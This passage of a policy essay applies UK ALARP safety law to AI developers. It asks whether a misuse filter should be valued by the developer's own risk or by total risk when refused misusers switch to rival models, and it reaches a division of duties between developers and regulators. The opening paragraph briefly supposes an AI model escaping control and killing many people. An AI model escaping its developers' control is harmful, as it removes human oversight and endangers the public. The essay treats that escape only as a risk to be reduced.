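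For loss of control, it hardly matters which reading is used. In the earlier example with rival B, A's safeguard lowered own risk by 0.8 percentage points and total risk by 0.792. If those are yearly chances and an escape would kill 10,000 people, the reductions are worth £181 million and £179 million a year. If A must spend up to ten times the benefit, the two readings give different answers only for safeguards that cost between £1.793 billion and £1.811 billion. If B's model would also escape in half of the cases that A's safeguard prevents, the reduction in total risk is worth only about £91 million, but a £300 million safeguard would still cost well under ten times that.

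### The case for weighing own risk

Section 3 of the 1974 Act protects people from risks to which the conduct of an undertaking exposes them. ONR therefore lists risks and sacrifices outside the duty holder's undertaking among the "invalid factors" in an ALARP judgment. This is stricter than HSE's example of railway fares, which left open whether an operator could choose to count risks outside its control. When two nuclear sites are neighbours, the operator of one may not justify leaving out a measure by citing what the other spends to control the resulting risk. They can make a joint case only if the same company owns both sites.

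A defender of total risk can cite a qualification to ONR's exclusion. The duty covers factors within a duty holder's control "or influence", including outside dangers that it can do something to reduce. A's refusals influence how many misusers reach the rival, so perhaps A should count the harm they do there. But ONR includes outside dangers so that duty holders will act on them, which might require A to warn the rival about a user it has banned. It is hard to see how the same words would let A credit its own filter with less benefit because refused misusers can go to the rival.

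Own risk is also easier to estimate. A can count the dangerous requests its model receives and test how much the model helps, but it cannot see what people do after it refuses them. Leaving *d* out amounts to assuming it is zero, which is almost certainly false. But wrongly assuming that nobody switches wastes money, while wrongly assuming that everybody does leads to deaths the filter would have prevented, and HSE expects duty holders to err on the side of safety. The case for including *d* is stronger where the evidence about switching is good, for instance if thousands of people have already downloaded an equally capable model with its safeguards removed.

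The best argument for own risk concerns equal treatment. Suppose A and B are the only competitors and neither has a filter. If A weighs the fall in total risk, its filter has a ratio of 14.7 and A may leave it out. B can reach the same result by the same calculation. Yet if both installed filters, they would together spend £600 million to prevent 0.09 attacks a year, a benefit of £204 million, so the ratio would be only 2.9.

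If A and B merged, the new company would have to install both filters, because misusers who moved from one of its models to the other would still be within its undertaking. On the total-risk reading, a company could therefore escape the duty by splitting in two. On the own-risk reading, both filters are required before and after the split. That reading also fits HSE's aim of a level playing field, since A's obligations do not shrink when B neglects its own.

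A defender of total risk will reply that the joint calculation assumes B's cooperation. If the regulator can't reach B, B spends nothing, and the £300 million A spends each year prevents nine deaths instead of ninety. This puts A at a real disadvantage, and the argument from the joint calculation is much stronger where one regulator can reach both companies. Even where no regulator can, if the duty lapsed whenever a competitor ignored it, every developer would have a reason to wait for another to ignore it first.

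### The case for weighing total risk

In *Edwards*, Asquith weighed the sacrifice against the risk that a measure would avert. HSE likewise describes the benefit of a measure in terms of the deaths and injuries it avoids. A's filter avoids nine deaths a year. If A weighs its own risk, it credits the filter with avoiding 50, although 41 of those people still die in attacks planned with the rival's model or with no model. The £2.26 million figure is the price of preventing one death, so it seems odd to apply it to the 41 deaths that the filter doesn't prevent.

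HSE's checklist only partly supports this argument. It tells duty holders to include every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, but the aim is to keep them from understating the benefits. By contrast, *Safety Risk Management*, from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, recommends putting a money value on a measure's safety "disbenefits" as well as its benefits. It does not say whether the disbenefits include harm that arises outside the operator's control.

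Section 3 imposes a duty about exposure, and A does expose the equivalent of those 50 people to danger each year. Under the Act, the prosecution does not have to show that they would otherwise have been safe. This is a good argument that A has a duty, but it is less satisfying on how much A must spend, because somebody has to value what the money buys, and a reduction in exposure that saves nobody is worth very little to the public.

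The argument from lost opportunities supports the same point. When A weighs total risk, its filter costs £33 million for each death it prevents. At the official value, £300 million spent elsewhere could prevent about 132 deaths instead of nine. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends consistent values for preventing harm because resources are limited and some safety spending costs more than it is worth.

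ALARP already departs from that ideal, because applying a factor of ten deliberately allows spending that could save more lives elsewhere. If A left out the filter, it would not have to use the £300 million to save anyone and could pay it out as a dividend. A defender of total risk can fairly reply that the engineers and computers needed to run the filter are real resources, whoever pays for them, and that a society that wastes them on symbolic measures will be less safe.

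This mainly means that A should look for a better safeguard. If its filter sends most misusers elsewhere, A might reduce risk more for the same money by investigating the most dangerous users and reporting them to the police, which could stop them from using any model. HSE expects duty holders to ask what more they can do before they ask what they may leave out, so showing that one filter is poor value is not enough.

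### Misusers who switch as a transferred risk

HSE requires duty holders to subtract some of the harm that a safety measure moves elsewhere from the measure's benefit. In the 2001 principles reproduced with its old circular, HSE distinguishes two cases. If a ventilation system protects workers by pumping fumes into the street, passers-by face the same hazard, and the employer must subtract the added risk to them from the benefit to the workers. If a builder puts up screens to catch falling objects, the workers who erect them might fall. That is a different hazard, which the builder must control separately.

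Switching looks more like the fumes example. The hazard is still that someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, but A's filter moves the misuser to another developer's model, much as the fumes move from the building to the street. Taken alone, this rule supports the total-risk reading.

In one HSE example, a chemical company stores less of a dangerous substance on its site and has road tankers deliver it as needed, which moves some of the risk to people along the route. The company must count that added risk, but "only to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control". HSE kept this limit when it rewrote the circular, but replaced the tanker example with one about workers who change drums on the site. It has since withdrawn that version too.

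The chemical company can choose its haulier and delivery times, and the employer with the ventilation system decides where to put the outlet. A has much less control over a misuser who leaves, because the misuser decides whether to try another model and the rival decides whether to help. Under HSE's rule, most of *D*, the extra harm through other sources, therefore stays out of A's calculation.

Some of the displaced harm remains within A's control. If a misuser switches to an older model that A still offers, A controls both models and must count the harm in full. The same may be true if A licenses its technology to the company that serves the misuser next. A also has some control over how it uses what it knows. If it bans an account for planning a poisoning and tells nobody, a regulator could argue that A was responsible for preventing part of the harm that follows.

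HSE's guidance gives another reason to doubt that switching is an ordinary transfer. It says a duty holder should not introduce a measure that creates more danger than it removes. In the case of the builder's screens, it makes that comparison between risks that are both "properly controlled". Applied to AI, this would mean comparing A's model with a rival's model that had reasonable safeguards. Misusers would then gain little from switching, and A could not count the rival's carelessness against the value of its own filter. HSE wrote this about a single duty holder with two hazards, so extending it to two companies is an inference, but a reasonable one.

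Counting only the risk a developer controls also restricts the arguments it can make in its own favour. Suppose A argues that the filter would delay its next model and let a less careful rival lead the industry, causing 0.06 more attacks a year. That harm, valued at £136 million, would outweigh the £113 million benefit of reducing A's own risk, so A could present the filter as dangerous. But A does not control whether the rival leads, just as it does not control where misusers go. If the calculation excludes the displaced attacks, it must also exclude the benefit of keeping a less careful rival from leading.

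Under ALARP as HSE and ONR describe it, a developer cannot rely on Anthropic's argument that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. A developer could instead weigh total risk throughout, but it would then have to count all its effects on other companies, harmful as well as good, including the races it speeds up and the techniques that others copy. It could not dismiss the harmful effects as its rivals' responsibility.

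### Why good practice comes before calculation

According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), duty holders making an ALARP judgment must apply relevant good practice before turning to any of these calculations. Neither HSE nor ONR lets anyone use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine that good practice.

The main reason is that somebody has already done the weighing. Before HSE recognises a standard as good practice, it must be satisfied that the standard takes account of the risks, the costs and technical feasibility. A company that repeated the exercise for its own site would usually reach the same result at greater expense, or use a favourable guess to reach a result that suited it better. Common standards also let inspectors treat similar companies alike. In the example, changing *d* from 0.7 to 0.8 changed the answer, so a rule that depended on each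 developer's private estimate of *d* would be very hard to enforce.

If a regulator recognised misuse filters as good practice for models above a certain capability, A could not justify omitting them by calculating that its misusers would go elsewhere. It could use a different safeguard, but would have to show that the resulting risk was no greater. Where an accident could harm large numbers of people, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure, which include a claim that misusers will probably go elsewhere.

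Rivals can still affect the standard in this way. HSE may recognise an unwritten practice if it is well defined and established in an industry, so a safeguard that most developers use is more likely to become compulsory than one that only A uses. HSE also allows a company to relax a standard it has set itself if the lower one is accepted as ALARP. A might say that this applies to its filter, but a rival's lack of a filter would not be enough to justify relaxing it. Somebody would have to judge that the lower standard satisfies the law, and HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good practice.

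Until that happens, a developer will struggle to justify switching off a working filter. HSE called relaxing a control "exceptional" and gave two examples of when it might be justified: new evidence that a substance is much less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. A rival's release fits neither example. It may reduce the number of attacks that people plan with A's model, but it doesn't reduce the number of people those attacks threaten. Rail companies face a similar presumption. Gilmartin, in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, written for RSSB, says it is "extremely hard to justify making safety worse" to save money.

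### Judging one risk and reporting the other

The arguments on each side suggest a division of labour between developers and government. A developer would decide whether to install a safeguard by its effect on the risk from its own undertaking, and would also report the effect on total risk. Government would make the decisions that trade one developer's risk against another's.

In the example, A would install the filter because its ratio of 2.65 is below ten. A would also tell the regulator that the filter costs 14.7 times the value of its reduction in total risk if *d* is 0.8, and give the ratio for other values of *d*. The higher ratio would not excuse A from installing the filter, but the regulator would learn from it that most of the remaining danger now comes through B, and that a filter there would do far more good. Once A has its filter, B's would prevent 0.081 attacks a year, worth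 £183 million, for the same cost of £300 million.

ONR already works in roughly this way. A nuclear company must justify its measures within its own undertaking, but when ONR decides how to respond, it may consider the effect on risk at another company's site. A regulator with that discretion could decide not to enforce a safeguard that had become pointless, without letting the company make that decision. ONR also regards some matters, such as national defence and electricity supply, as outside its authority. By analogy, ministers would judge a claim that A must stay ahead of a hostile country's developers.

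This arrangement has two drawbacks. If every refused misuser switches to an equally good model, A pays £300 million a year to save nobody until the government acts, and it may never act. Weighing own risk could also favour safeguards that only send misusers to other models. Suppose A can afford only one of two teams for now. One would run a filter that lowers own risk by 0.05 attacks a year and total risk by 0.009. The other would help the police identify attackers, lowering own risk by 0.04 and total risk by 0.035. A should fund the second team first, but looking only at own risk would favour the first. ALARP would still require both if neither cost was grossly disproportionate, so the marginal share is useful here for deciding the order.

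One exception seems necessary. A developer should not have to install a safeguard that would clearly increase total risk. In the example, if 80% of refused misusers switch to the rival, A's safeguard could increase total risk only if the rival's model gave them more than about a 1.2% chance of success, compared with 1% for A's. They would also have to have overlooked the more effective model until A refused them. That is possible but unusual, and A should have to prove it.

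The reported figure would be only as accurate as the estimate of *d*, and A would have an incentive to overestimate *d*. A regulator could check the estimate better than any developer could, because it could ask several companies for records of banned accounts and look for the same people opening new accounts elsewhere. Users of downloaded models would not appear in those records, so the comparison would underestimate switching, but it would give the regulator a minimum to use instead of a guess.
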